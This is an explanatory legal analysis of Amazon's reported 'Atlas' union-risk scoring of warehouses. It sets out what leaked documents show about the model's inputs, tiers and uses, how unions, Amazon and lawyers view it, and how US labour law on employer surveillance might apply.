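# Legality of Amazon's Atlas union-risk scoring under labour and privacy law

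## What Amazon's documents say about Atlas

Atlas is an internal Amazon model that scores the company's warehouses by the risk that their workers will form a union, strike or take other collective action. Amazon has used it to rank sites in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Workers in all three countries have a legal right to organise. All three also have rules on what an employer may do with information about its staff, though these vary widely in strength. The question is whether those laws allow an employer to keep such a ranking.

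The documents emerged from a dispute over a single Amazon warehouse, YVR2 in Delta, British Columbia. In July 2025 the British Columbia Labour Relations Board, the provincial tribunal for disputes between employers and unions, certified Unifor, a Canadian private-sector union, to represent the workers there. It did so without a vote, after finding that Amazon had interfered with the organising drive. In a later complaint, Unifor (2025) accused Amazon of raising pay at its other fulfilment centres in the area while withholding the annual rise at YVR2, and attributed this to "anti-union animus". In hearings on other complaints, Amazon had to hand over internal documents on how it trains managers and tracks union activity. The board ruled in May 2026 that Unifor could not use them, since its complaints had not raised training. But the documents had come out in public hearings and were not under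 a sealing order, and Unifor passed them to reporters.

The first report was *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026), published by the Canadian business outlet The Logic on 1 June. It described the ranking of sites but did not use the name Atlas. Little followed until 14 September, when the American socialist magazine Jacobin published *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026). Two days later, *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) examined Amazon's spreadsheets warehouse by warehouse. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026), published on the news site Truthout on 30 September, gave the fullest account of the model and was the first of these headlines to mention AI. TechRadar covered the story on 8 October in *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system* (Collins,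 2026), and openDemocracy reported on the British sites on 16 October in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026).

Fong, Rosenblum and Breese all link to the same file, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The file also reached the press through one side of a lawsuit-like dispute. Still, Amazon reportedly objected before the board that the documents were "legally irrelevant", which does not challenge their authenticity.

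### From complaints to a labour score

Amazon describes Atlas as a "labour risk framework" for evaluating "emerging workforce issues, labour union targets, and internal or external labour threats". The description begins on page 19 of the file, in an appendix to what look like training slides for managers in Canada.

Amazon feeds the model "hundreds of data points". Some describe the warehouse and its surroundings, including the temperature inside and outside the building, the local minimum wage and other economic conditions, and the warehouse's distance from another workplace with union activity. Others must begin as records about individual workers, even if Amazon combines them before they reach the model. Rosenblum lists the training employees have completed, how long they stay, how many leave, and health and safety incidents from simple first-aid cases to serious injuries.

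Amazon also uses what workers write on Voice of the Associate, its internal electronic board for comments and complaints, and their answers to a daily survey question that its Connections programme sends to every employee at a computer or workstation. It also collects posts from outside forums, including Reddit. Its stated purpose is "to understand the tenor of the discussion at the site level".

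Amazon next runs a keyword analysis, which picks out phrases and "common keywords" from this text and looks at how many upvotes and other reactions a comment draws and whether they are positive, negative or neutral. Managers can then do a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". That phrase is probably the most important one in the appendix for the law on personal data, but it is ambiguous. The "worker population" could be a night shift, a loading dock or just the dozen people who wrote the posts. Amazon says the aim is for managers to "look around corners to identify developing themes" and "tailor strategic responses for addressing emerging risk", which does not resolve the ambiguity.

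The file includes some high-level results of the text analysis. Press reports that over three months, comments on Voice of the Associate were mostly negative in every region that Amazon tracked. The company sorts complaints into themes that it calls "voice vectors". The top theme in 60 percent of North American regions was treatment by process assistants, the hourly workers who help to direct others on the warehouse floor. In its summary, Amazon mentions favouritism and rudeness and concludes that they contributed to "a toxic workplace environment and overall low morale". An employer would have good reason to want this information even if it faced no prospect of a union.

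Alongside the comments Amazon keeps a log of "employee relations events". By Rosenblum's account managers enter all the organising activity that they detect, and each event gets a severity score. Among the "high severity" events are:

- employees signing union cards, the forms by which workers declare support for a union
- groups of workers approaching management with demands
- protests, sickouts and work stoppages

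Unlike a temperature reading or a turnover rate, this log depends on someone seeing a worker sign a card, or hearing about it, before a manager can record it. How managers learn of a signing is a separate issue from how the model uses the information, and possibly a more serious one under labour law.

Amazon uses these inputs to calculate a labour score from 100 to 900, labelled a "Labour Continuity Score" in some of its tables. A low score means high risk, and Amazon notes in the appendix that higher scores are "better" for its leaders. It then sorts the sites into five tiers. In Tier 1 "future activity is imminent", while Tier 5 sites have "no immediate perceived risk". Fong explains that Tier 2 holds "high risk" sites, with scores between 200 and 300, that Amazon expects to reach Tier 1 eventually, and that Tier 3 holds sites where it thinks labour activity is possible.

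The reporters differ on how a warehouse gets into Tier 1. Rosenblum and Breese both present the tiers as bands of the score. As Fong reads it, only Tiers 2 to 5 work this way, with a mathematical forecasting model moving sites between them, while Tier 1 is for sites where card signing or a campaign is already under way. Press supports Fong and quotes a "direct 3rd party, i.e., union, campaign" as a criterion. If they are right, Tier 1 is largely a record of organising that Amazon already knew about, rather than a forecast.

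### Site by site

One example is the entry for LDJ5, a sortation centre on Staten Island in New York. The site is across the street from JFK8, where workers voted in 2022 for the first union at an Amazon site in North America, so the measure of nearness to union activity would presumably have raised its risk score. Amazon listed the leading issues of concern as "bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, leadership/management, temperature". It noted that "internal activists" were organising, a term Rosenblum takes to mean workers at the site. It also compared the site's recent months and marked the trend "Risk Increase" in a bright red box.

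Most of that line lists problems a company could fix. The rest is about union organising, and Amazon put both under the heading of risk. The other entries that Press describes also combine the two, and eight of them appear below. The first three come from Press's account of sites where organising was already under way, and the other five come from Amazon's Tier 2 list.

| Site | Tier | Organising that Amazon noted | Complaints that Amazon noted |
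|---|---|---|---|
| SWF1, Rock Tavern, New York | 1 | SWF1United and the Teamsters union | Pay, time off in bad weather, shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries |
| DDT6, Pontiac, Michigan | 1 | "Card Solicitation Attempt" involving the Teamsters | Safety, leadership |
| KSBD, San Bernardino, California | 1 | "Internal Activists" | Pay, management, safety culture |
| DJT6, Riverside, California | 2 | None reported | Required rates for stowing and picking goods |
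| DIL3, Chicago | 2 | None reported | Favouritism by managers |
| BHM1, Bessemer, Alabama | 2 | None reported | Weekly shifts, attendance |
| SOR3, Portland | 2 | None reported | Women's restrooms |
| SNJ1, Woodland Park, New Jersey | 2 | None reported | Music playlists, noise |

Sixteen warehouses were in Tier 1. According to Sagan, one was YVR2 in Delta. Two were British: BHX4 near Coventry, and EMA4, a £500m robotic fulfilment centre in Sutton Coldfield, on the edge of Birmingham. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that the file mentions an "active organising campaign" for BHX4 and earlier strike action for EMA4. Amazon would have known about the organising at Coventry without a model, because workers there held the first formal strike against the company in Britain in January 2023, and the GMB union lost a recognition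 ballot at the site by 28 votes in July 2024.

Some of the tier placements are hard to explain. Bessemer had held two union elections by the time Amazon gathered this data, but was in Tier 2. Sutton Coldfield was in Tier 1, though the event that Novara Media mentions had already happened. Either Amazon knew of something at Sutton Coldfield that the press has not reported, or the rule for entering Tier 1 is looser than Fong describes.

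### What Amazon uses the scores for

Amazon writes in the appendix that the tiers can inform "staffing decisions, resource planning, standard actions, and ownership". "Ownership" presumably means who in the company is responsible for a site. The goal is to "mitigate risks to Amazon labour structure". Amazon also refers to "disruptive labour events", which Breese reads as including attempts to form a union as well as sit-ins.

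"Staffing decisions" could refer to how many employee relations specialists Amazon assigns to a site, which is how a reader in human resources would probably take it, or to hiring, transfers and dismissals among warehouse workers. If Amazon had used a union-risk score for the second purpose, the legal case against it would be much stronger, because workers would have lost something as a result. Nothing in the published material shows that Amazon did this.

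According to Rosenblum, Amazon's spreadsheet shows a threat of union activity at four of the Tier 1 sites high enough to justify sending in the "rapid response" team. The description of the team's members as "union busters" who travel to wherever workers are organising is the reporter's, not Amazon's. Fong observes that the documents do not show how Amazon deploys its employee relations staff in response to the risks it identifies.

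The Atlas material does not show what such a team does, but there is an account of one at Delta. Amazon sent a Rapid Response Team there in February 2024, some months after Unifor's drive became public. Press, drawing on the labour board's 2025 decision, describes managers from elsewhere in Canada and from the United States who "pulsed" workers one by one, and telephone calls to absent employees that Amazon described as "wellness checks". The board found that the union campaign was a factor in the deployment. Amazon said the team had come to find and address workplace concerns. Delta was a Tier 1 site, but Press does not report that a labour score prompted the visit, and the public campaign would have been reason enough without one.

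### What is not known

The published accounts list the inputs to the Atlas score but not their weights, so nobody outside Amazon can say how much each one counts. If card signing and strikes make up most of the score, Atlas is close to a tally of union activity. If injuries, heat and turnover do, it is closer to a general index of discontent, and Amazon's description of it as a way to find where workers need support is more plausible.

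The model's accuracy is equally unclear. DJT6 in Riverside had the lowest score of any Tier 2 site, 223, and has since had three walkouts, the latest on 2 September 2026. This suggests the model may be accurate, but DJT6 is only one warehouse and was already near the top of the list. A proper test would compare how many Tier 2 sites later saw organising with how many in Tiers 3 to 5 did, but Amazon has not published those figures.

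It is also unclear how much of Atlas is AI. In summarising the slides, Fong mentions machine learning in connection with the daily survey answers, but describes the scoring itself as mathematical forecasting. Rosenblum says that Atlas "uses AI" to find phrases and keywords. Software can count keywords without machine learning, and a weighted checklist could produce a score from 100 to 900. The distinction makes little legal difference, because neither the right to organise nor the definition of personal data depends on what software the employer uses.

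The spreadsheets use data from 2024, and Amazon has not said whether it has changed the model since. Its spokesperson answered Breese in the present tense ("This is site/building level activity only"), which suggests that the company still uses some version of the model.

It is unclear whether Atlas holds information on any named worker. Amazon denies that it tracks individuals' opinions or union membership, and the entries that Press and Rosenblum quote name unions and complaints but no employee. But the spreadsheet also mentions "internal activists", who are particular people, and whoever typed those words may well have known who they were.

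The training slides in the same file deal more directly with individuals. In them, Amazon asks staff to find "informal leaders", employees with influence over their co-workers, and to talk with them often in the hope that they volunteer useful information. It also tells managers not to threaten, interrogate, promise or spy, a list it abbreviates as TIPS. For instance, a manager who overhears workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's should not suddenly start eating there. None of the reports connects the search for informal leaders with the Atlas scores. But the slides show that Amazon knew the law restricts spying on organisers, at least when a manager does it in person.

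### Labour law and data protection law

Labour law and privacy law both bear on Atlas, but they protect different things. Labour law gives workers the right to form and join unions, and forbids employers to interfere with that right or punish people for using it. In the United States and Canada such interference is an unfair labour practice, and labour boards hear the complaints. Surveillance can count as interference. The US National Labor Relations Board lists "Coercive Actions (Surveillance, etc)" among the allegations in a case that involves the Amazon Labor Union. Motive often matters too, which is why Unifor took care to allege animus in its complaint about the pay rise. A board that finds a violation may be able to order strong remedies. Unifor's certification at Delta, for example, resulted from a remedial order against Amazon (Doorey, 2026, *The Odyssey*). British law has somewhat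 different rules, which forbid employers to impose a detriment on workers for their union activity or to keep a blacklist of union members.

Data protection law applies whatever the employer thinks of unions. It covers personal data, meaning information that relates to a living person who is or could be identified. An organisation that holds such data needs a lawful ground for using it and must tell people how it uses their data. Under UK law, trade union membership is special category data, which has stricter conditions. In North America, the rules vary by state and province, and some workers have few or no such rights.

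Atlas could therefore be lawful under labour law but unlawful under privacy law, or the reverse. If the finished ranking contains only building codes and numbers, it might hold no personal data but still be part of an unlawful attempt to stop a union, depending on how Amazon acted on it. If Amazon used the scores only to repair air conditioning and replace scanners, a union would have little basis for a complaint to a labour board. But the injury records and workers' posts that went into the model could still be personal data, and Amazon would still have to justify using them for that purpose.

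## How unions, Amazon and lawyers see its legality

Most public critics of Atlas do not separate labour law from privacy law, and some do not mention the law at all. They say Amazon should not predict where its workers will organise. Amazon replies that it looks at buildings rather than people, and does so to help the people who work in them. Some unions, academics and campaigners think much of this kind of monitoring is currently lawful, and want legislatures to stop it.

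### Scoring and the right to organise

Rachel Fagan, an organiser for GMB, thinks Atlas adds to Amazon's existing advantages, which she sees as already outweighing the workers'. She told Breese that Amazon uses the technology to "essentially outwit or manoeuvre workers that want to organise". She did not explain how, but it probably helps by giving Amazon early warning. Union campaigns tend to start quietly, because workers fear how their managers will react. An employer that learns of a campaign early can send in its own people, or settle the most popular grievance, before the union has signed up many members. Workers might well welcome the settlement, but it would deprive the union of its best argument.

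Fagan also said that with Atlas the surveillance "becomes more personal". She may mean that Amazon is now looking at what workers think as well as how fast they work. But a score for a whole building is much less personal than Amazon's existing logs, which record every item a warehouse worker scans and the seconds between scans.

GMB has also called the tools "Orwellian", but Fagan was more careful in the comments Novara Media reported. She said the British public deserve to know "if Amazon bosses are using Atlas or similar AI-fuelled systems in the UK". Her caution is sensible because, although Amazon ranked two British warehouses, no report has yet shown a British manager acting on a score.

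Garfield Hylton, a 62-year-old GMB member who works at the Coventry warehouse, goes further than his union. He told Breese that workers should decide for themselves whether to unionise and that "the employer should not be interfering", adding, "If you're then monitoring, you're undermining a process deliberately and willfully." On this view, monitoring is itself interference, whatever Amazon does with the results. Hylton had only just heard of Atlas from GMB and has no first-hand knowledge of how it works, but his response shows how a worker may react on learning of it. That could matter legally in the United States, where an employer can break the law merely by giving workers the impression that it is watching their union activity.

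Amazon notes that higher scores, meaning a lower risk of union activity, are "better" for its leaders. Michael Newman, a partner at the London law firm Leigh Day, said this wording "makes it clear that they think the union is bad". He told Breese that it was "a very different story" from Amazon's earlier assurances that it does not try to stop workers joining a union.

Newman's inference is reasonable, but it does not show that Amazon's assurances were false. Atlas also covers strikes and sit-ins, which almost any employer would want fewer of. That does not explain why Amazon gives a high severity rating to signing a union card, which disrupts nothing. So Newman is probably right about Amazon's view of unions, which the company has hardly hidden. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked whether the company "basically" hates trade unions, its executive Jennifer Kearney answered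 that "our preference is working directly with our employees". An employer can hold that preference without trying to prevent anyone from joining a union, so Newman would also need evidence of what Amazon did with the scores.

Justin Gniposky, organising director of the Canadian union Unifor, told Rosenblum that Amazon treats the right to unionise as "a threat to be managed and then eliminated". Speaking to Sagan about the training slides in the same file, he accused the company of teaching managers to "manipulate, harass workers" into deciding that they do not need a union.

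None of these four statements names a law that the scoring breaks. Fagan and Hylton complain of unfairness, although Hylton's complaint could fairly easily be turned into a legal claim. Newman comments on Amazon's attitude. Gniposky invokes a legal right but does not say that scoring a warehouse violates it.

Unifor accuses Amazon of breaking the law through conduct other than the ranking. Besides its complaint about pay at Delta, the union alleges, according to Sagan, that Amazon disobeyed the British Columbia board's orders and displayed anti-union messages on internal systems. The board sided with Unifor on pay in February 2026, and Amazon has since raised wages at the warehouse. When Unifor tried to put the internal documents before the board, it argued that they could help show whether "anti-union animus" had motivated the conduct in its complaints. The union was offering the site rankings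 and training slides as evidence of motive, rather than alleging that the ranking itself was an offence.

GMB Union (2024) also announced a legal claim on a separate issue. In this "inducement claim", workers accuse their employer of encouraging them to give up their union and collective bargaining rights. The union alleged that Amazon had tried to coerce staff into cancelling their membership.

A Missouri case is closer to a legal challenge to monitoring itself. Privacy International's *Missouri workers file unfair labour practice charge against Amazon* describes a charge that workers at a warehouse in St Peters brought to the US National Labor Relations Board in May 2024. They alleged that Amazon's intrusive surveillance interfered with their right to unionise, because constant video and audio recording, analysed by AI, made it hard for them to talk to one another about injuries and working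 conditions. That argument is harder to apply to Atlas. Workers may stop talking when they know a camera is recording them, but workers at LDJ5 and Coventry did not know about the score, so it could not have had that effect.

### Amazon's answer

Amazon rejects the description of Atlas as "individual employee monitoring or surveillance". Its spokesperson told Breese that the activity is at site or building level only. The company does not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership, the spokesperson said, or any "personal data". Nor does it use Atlas to monitor dissent. It uses the model to "help us understand where associates need more support" and to make sure that it addresses the issues they raise. ("Associates" is Amazon's word for its warehouse workers.)

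There is a decent case for scoring buildings, since a company with hundreds of warehouses needs some way to find the ones with broken equipment and bad supervisors. It is also much milder than what some employers have done. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) describes how IRI Consultants gathered details of hospital employees' personalities, finances, family backgrounds and union involvement in 2021. The firm's clients could then get a score for each worker's likelihood of organising or voting for a union. If Amazon's account is accurate, Atlas contains no comparable information about individual workers.

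Amazon's stated purpose of learning where workers need support is hard to accept as its only one, because that would not require measuring how far a warehouse is from another with union activity. Amazon could want both to support workers and to avoid a union. A company that hopes to avoid a union has good reason to fix the problems that lead workers to want one, and it could use the same spreadsheet for both purposes.

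Amazon has not said whether its denial about personal data refers to the finished scores and rankings or to what goes into the model. The entries that reporters have published mostly support a claim that the scores and rankings name nobody. A claim that no personal data goes into the model is difficult to reconcile with Amazon's own list of inputs, which includes workers' posts and survey answers. Amazon did not respond when Rosenblum asked about Atlas, so most of what is publicly known of its position comes from the statement to Breese.

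Amazon has defended its dealings with unions in more general terms. Its spokesperson Brad Glasser told Sagan in June 2026 that the company "has followed the law" and will continue to do so. He argued that decisions for and against having a union deserve equal protection, and that it is "a perfectly legal practice to talk openly, candidly and respectfully about these topics". Glasser was answering questions about the documents as a whole, and his defence fits the training slides better than the scoring. In one slide, Amazon tells managers in Alberta and Ontario that it expects them to share its opinion that unions are not the best choice for its employees. Whether Amazon may collect and rank information about where workers are organising is a separate question.

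### The argument that the law has a gap

Lawyers and campaigners who want new legislation concede that current law may not cover much of this monitoring. The fullest US version of this argument comes from Frerick and colleagues, who work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, and the National Institute for Workers' Rights. They published in July 2026, before the press had reported the name Atlas, but they describe something very similar at Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain. Whole Foods reportedly kept a heat map of its stores, with more than two dozen measures of how likely each was to unionise. These included staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human resources "tipline", safety violations and the distance to a union office.

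Frerick and colleagues call such practices "algorithmic unionbusting", the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove organisers. They argue that American labour law does little about it because its rules on surveillance grew out of cases about managers with binoculars and guards in car parks. The labour board objects when an employer starts watching union activity in an unusual way that tends to coerce workers. Drawing on the legal scholar Charlotte Garden, they point out that an employer may generally continue a practice it adopted before the organising began, which gives a well-advised employer a reason to start monitoring early and to monitor everyone.

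No federal law obliges American employers to tell workers about surveillance, and workers cannot easily complain about a system they do not know exists. Atlas came to light only through the Delta dispute. Frerick and colleagues find little help in privacy law either. Of the 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, they count only California as giving workers any protection.

They also cite surveys of union organisers, who reported electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. Organisers are not neutral observers. Their figures show only that surveillance has spread, and some of it may have been illegal all along.

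Frerick and colleagues mainly propose forbidding employers to collect or use worker data to oppose a union campaign, even with the worker's consent, and letting workers sue over violations. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, a bill now before Congress, would ban using worker data to surveil union activity. Whether such a ban would cover Atlas depends on how legislators define worker data, because Amazon could argue that a building's score is not data about any worker. Frerick and colleagues seem to anticipate this argument, since they ask for collective privacy rights that take account of "aggregated, inferential data".

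They also want the labour board to presume that intrusive surveillance is unlawful under the existing statute. This request is slightly at odds with their claim that the law has a gap. It suggests that part of the problem is how the board has read the law, which a board with different views could change without Congress.

Seema Patel, a fellow and lecturer at Stanford Law School, takes a similar view of Amazon's cameras. In comments on Stanford Law School's *You feel like you're in prison* (2024), she says that AI lets warehouse employers keep "24/7 unregulated" recordings of their workers. Her remarks appeared in press coverage of workers who claimed that the same surveillance violated existing labour law. Her description and the workers' claim can both be right if the law covers the surveillance but nobody enforces it in time to help them.

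In Britain the argument is more about workers' say in decisions. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the TUC, the federation of British unions, called for "employment-specific legislation" on AI in the TUC's *government is still “ducking the issue” of regulating AI at work* (2024). In *Make Work Pay*, its response to a government consultation in September 2026, the TUC complains that employers bring in monitoring technology without consulting or negotiating with staff. It cites a 2020 survey by the union Prospect, in which more than 70 percent of 7,500 members had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. IPPR's *Negotiating the future of work surveillance* agrees that UK law gives workers little scope to influence such decisions.

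The TUC wants the government to keep its promise to make employers consult and negotiate over surveillance technology with unions, or with elected staff representatives where there is no union. If such rules had covered Atlas, they would probably have revealed it much sooner, but would not necessarily have stopped it. A duty to negotiate "with a view to agreement" is weaker than a ban on scoring sites for union risk, and staff representatives at a warehouse without a recognised union might have little leverage.

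Lawyers who advise employers are more doubtful about new rules, though they express their doubts mildly. In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) set out existing data protection, employment and equality law and ask whether the government's proposals would bring clarity or "simply add complexity" for businesses. Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring* notes that the government accepts that these laws, along with human rights and health and safety law, already apply to workplace monitoring.

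These laws apply to monitoring in general, and listing them doesn't show whether any of them forbids a union-risk score. Still, the employers' side has a point, because GMB brought its inducement claim and the Missouri workers filed their charge under existing law, and Amazon's critics have not yet tested Atlas against it.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

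- Is it unlawful for an employer to watch union activity if it does nothing more? Hylton's objection assumes that this is wrong, at least. Amazon has not claimed a right to do it, and says instead that it does not monitor individuals.
- What did Amazon use the scores for? Fagan says it was to outmanoeuvre organisers, and Amazon says it was to find sites that needed support. The published documents would fit either account.
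- Does personal data go into the model? Amazon's denial is clear about individuals' opinions and union membership, but less clear about the posts and records from which it builds a site's score.
- Who can enforce the rules? Unifor has a labour board that has already ruled against Amazon, and British workers can bring some claims themselves. Frerick and colleagues want American workers to have a right to sue under new privacy laws, because government agencies are often too slow for a union election.

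## Whether monitoring union activity is unlawful in the United States

An American employer may know that its workers are organising and record what it knows. It breaks federal labour law when it makes unusual efforts to find out, or leads workers to think it is keeping track of them, in a way that would tend to frighten them out of organising. Judges and the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides these cases, developed this rule mainly for monitoring by supervisors and cameras, and no reported decision applies it to a score for a building. On the published facts, the score would be hard to challenge, but Amazon's log of workers signing union cards looks easier to challenge.

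### What the statute forbids

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 has no section on surveillance. Section 7 gives most private-sector workers the right to organise, bargain collectively and act together for "mutual aid or protection". As Frerick and colleagues explain, this right applies even without a union campaign, so two warehouse workers talking about their pay are exercising it. A thread on Voice of the Associate in which several workers complain about broken scanners may therefore well be protected activity, even if none of them has thought of joining a union.

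Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labour practice to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" workers who exercise those rights. The Board asks whether the employer's conduct would reasonably tend to have that effect, so nobody has to prove that a particular worker was intimidated. In most cases the Board does not need to find a bad motive either. Surveillance is a partial exception, because the employer's reason for watching often distinguishes spying from a manager's ordinary rounds.

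Section 8(a)(3) forbids an employer to discriminate in hiring, firing or conditions of work in order to discourage union membership. Under the Board's *Wright Line* test of 1980, workers must show that they engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew of it, and that hostility to it helped to motivate the decision. The employer then loses unless it shows that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Atlas log could help to show that Amazon knew about an organising drive, which is often hard to prove. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022), a memo by the Board's then General Counsel, added that an employer may violate section 8(a)(3) if an algorithm uses protected activity to screen applicants or discipline staff. But a claim under this section requires someone who lost a job, a shift or a promotion, and no report has linked such a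 loss to a labour score.

Under section 8(c), an employer's views, arguments and opinions cannot be an unfair labour practice, or evidence of one, unless they contain a threat or a promise of benefit. Press notes that Amazon uses slides to teach managers the acronym FORE, for the facts, opinions, rules and experiences they may share with workers. This guidance fits section 8(c) closely, even though Amazon prepared the slides for Canada.

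Section 8(c)'s wording on evidence could also weaken criticism that relies on the tone of the Atlas documents. Amazon could argue that its remark about higher scores being "better" is an opinion, which the Board cannot treat as evidence. That argument might fail, because section 8(c) covers the expression and dissemination of views, and Amazon wrote the remark for its own leaders.

### What counts as surveillance

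The Board has long treated recording workers' protected activity differently from merely watching it. Quimbee's *F.W. Woolworth Co*, a summary of a 1993 Board case, describes how off-duty employees stood outside the retailer's stores during a labour dispute and gave out handbills urging customers to shop elsewhere. They did not block the doors, and they moved aside when a manager asked. Woolworth photographed and videotaped them, and the Board ruled against the company. Anyone could have watched the leafleters, but a recording lasts, and workers may fear that their employer will use it against them later. In the NLRB's *Trailmobile Trailer, LLC*, where an employer had installed cameras, the Board asked whether recording had "a reasonable tendency to interfere with protected activity" and put the burden of justifying it on the employer.

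Amazon's log of card signings, like the photographs in Woolworth, is a lasting record of union activity. The comparison is imperfect because the leafleters could see the camera and each photograph showed a face, while an Atlas entry may contain only a date, a site and a severity score.

When an employer monitors union activity without a camera, the legality depends on whether it did something out of the ordinary. A good recent guide is *NCRNC, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The decision matters for Amazon because an employer that loses before the Board can appeal to that court wherever in the country the dispute arose.

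The employer was the Northeast Center for Rehabilitation and Brain Injury, where a union began organising in June 2019. After the union asked for an election, managers handed out "fact of the day" flyers each morning and reported each afternoon on how employees had reacted, including whether they asked questions, made eye contact or crumpled the paper. Northeast also began a "Manager on Duty" programme, in which managers appeared on floors and shifts where they did not normally work, stood by the time clock and looked out for "suspicious activities". When Tara Golden, a manager whom Northeast later fired, raised concerns, her supervisors told her that Northeast was "trying to figure out who was for the Union and who wasn't".

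The Board found both practices unlawful, but the court agreed only about the Manager on Duty programme. It held that the flyers were protected speech and that managers could report reactions they would notice in any conversation. Employers may investigate what their workers think of unions, as long as they do so without coercion. The court found the programme unlawful because managers had conspicuously changed their routine during the campaign, without a good explanation, to find out who supported the union.

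Much of this favours Amazon. Northeast's managers produced something like a daily sentiment report on identifiable employees, and the court did not object, whereas Atlas, as far as anyone outside Amazon knows, reports sentiment for whole buildings.

The D.C. Circuit also repeated an old rule that a union which organises in public "cannot demand that management must hide". Much of the organising at Amazon's American Tier 1 sites was public. According to press reports, workers at Rock Tavern held a rally and practice picket on Cyber Monday in 2023, workers at Pontiac struck during Prime Week that year, and more than a hundred workers walked out at San Bernardino in July 2024. Amazon could lawfully note all of this.

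An employer can also break the law without watching anyone. In the NLRB's *Flexsteel Industries, Inc* (1993), a personnel manager told an employee of a rumour that the employee had started the union campaign, and some weeks later of another that he was passing out union cards. The Board ruled that this created an unlawful impression of surveillance. Its test is whether employees would reasonably assume from the employer's statement that their union activities were under surveillance. It did not matter that the manager spoke only of rumours, or that nobody had proved actual spying. The Board reasoned that workers should be free to join a campaign "without the fear that members of management are peering over their shoulders".

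One Board member, Oviatt, dissented on this point. He thought Clark would have concluded only that the manager had heard the same gossip as everyone else, because Clark was close to McFarland and had already heard the first rumour from his co-workers. Small differences like these can decide a case. Barnes & Thornburg's *Labor Board* describes a case in which an executive's remarks showed only a general awareness of already open organising, and the Board found no violation. Proskauer, another law firm, reports that a violation was found where an employer revealed that it knew of protected activity but did not say how it had found out.

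By this standard, an Atlas entry such as "internal activists" is closer to general awareness than to McFarland's remarks, because it does not single anyone out. An entry about a named worker's card would be much closer to *Flexsteel* if the worker learned of it.

### The inputs to Atlas

Several of the inputs do not involve surveillance of union activity, because Amazon can measure a warehouse's temperature, look up the minimum wage or find the distance to a unionised building without observing anyone's organising. Four other sources need closer examination.

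Anyone can read public Reddit posts, so reading them is somewhat like walking past a picket. But Abruzzo cites a 2019 Board decision, *National Captioning Institute*, for the rule that an employer may not intentionally monitor the Facebook posts of pro-union employees. That employer was following particular people because they supported the union. A program that collects every post on a warehouse forum and counts complaints about breaks is different, especially as most Reddit users do not post under their own names. Amazon's position would be much weaker if managers searched the forum for talk of union cards and then tried to identify who wrote the posts. The "deep dive" that Amazon describes could include this, but nobody has shown that it happened.

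**Voice of the Associate.** Workers who post on Amazon's own board expect Amazon to read it, so it is hard to call that spying. But in *AdvancePierre Foods* (2018), which Abruzzo also cites, an employer broke the law by going back through footage from an existing break-room security camera to look at employees handing out union literature. By the same reasoning, Amazon may read everything on its board but should not search it to identify union supporters. The published descriptions of the keyword analysis do not list the keywords, so it is unclear whether Amazon searches for union terms such as "Teamsters" or only for terms about working conditions, such as "scanner" and "restroom".

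**The daily survey.** An employer may not force workers into what the Board has called an "observable choice" for or against a union. Abruzzo went further, listing coercive questioning through personality tests designed to measure how likely someone is to want a union among practices that are already illegal. The two cases she cited are narrower. In one, an employer asked a job applicant directly about union membership, and in the other, an employer asked employees to appear in an anti-union film. Neither closely resembles a daily question about equipment or supervisors. Fong thinks Amazon collects such feedback partly to measure labour unrest, and he may be right, but under *NCRNC* that purpose would not make a harmless question coercive.

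What Amazon does with the answers creates a separate risk. If an employer asks for complaints during a union campaign and promises to fix them, section 8(c) may not protect that promise. In the case Barnes & Thornburg describe, the employer won on surveillance but lost over unlawful promises of this kind. A survey that runs every day at every site is safer in this respect than one that starts when union cards appear.

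**Managers' logs of card signing** carry the most legal risk, because workers usually have reason to hide that they have signed, and the Board recognises a right to keep union activities confidential. Whether a log is lawful would probably depend on how the manager found out. Managers may report cards they see on a canteen table or hear about from a worker who volunteers the information, but they may not report what they learn by starting to linger in the break room or by questioning people about who has signed. Amazon's training against spying helps the company a little, but it does not show what managers actually did.

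A union could argue that classifying card signings as "high severity" events encourages managers to look for them. In *NCRNC*, the court excused reports of what managers noticed in ordinary contact with staff, but not a programme that sent managers out to watch. If Amazon told its American managers to be alert for union cards, its log would start to resemble that programme.

Combining the inputs probably does less to make the scoring unlawful than critics suppose. An employer learns more from hundreds of data points than from any one of them, but the Board looks at all the circumstances together to decide whether the conduct would tend to intimidate workers. A calculation has no obvious tendency to do that unless workers know about it.

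### Monitoring that workers do not know about

Amazon's best argument is that a score nobody knew about could not have frightened anyone. This has real support in case law. The D.C. Circuit treats monitoring as unlawful only if it has a reasonable tendency to intimidate, and it quoted a 2015 decision by another appeals court that the National Labor Relations Board cannot ignore this "critical coercion element". Taken literally, though, the argument has the odd result that employers would be safer from liability the better they hid their spying.

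An older line of authority contradicts that result. Abruzzo cites *NLRB v. Grower-Shipper Vegetable Association*, a 1941 appeals court case, for the rule that surveillance of protected activity is unlawful whether the employer does it openly or covertly. In *Flexsteel*, Oviatt also assumed that secret surveillance is a separate category. He wrote that an employer that watches without telling anyone engages in actual surveillance but creates no impression of it. He did not need to decide when secret surveillance is illegal.

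There are two ways to reconcile the rule against covert surveillance with the requirement that an employer's conduct be coercive. One is to ask how a reasonable worker would react on finding out, in which case secrecy is no defence. The other relies on the word "interfere" in section 8(a)(1). An employer that secretly learns of a union drive and moves its leaders to different shifts has interfered with the drive, whether or not the leaders ever find out why. The second reading explains the harm more persuasively, but it makes the case depend on what the employer did with the information, which the documents about Atlas do not show.

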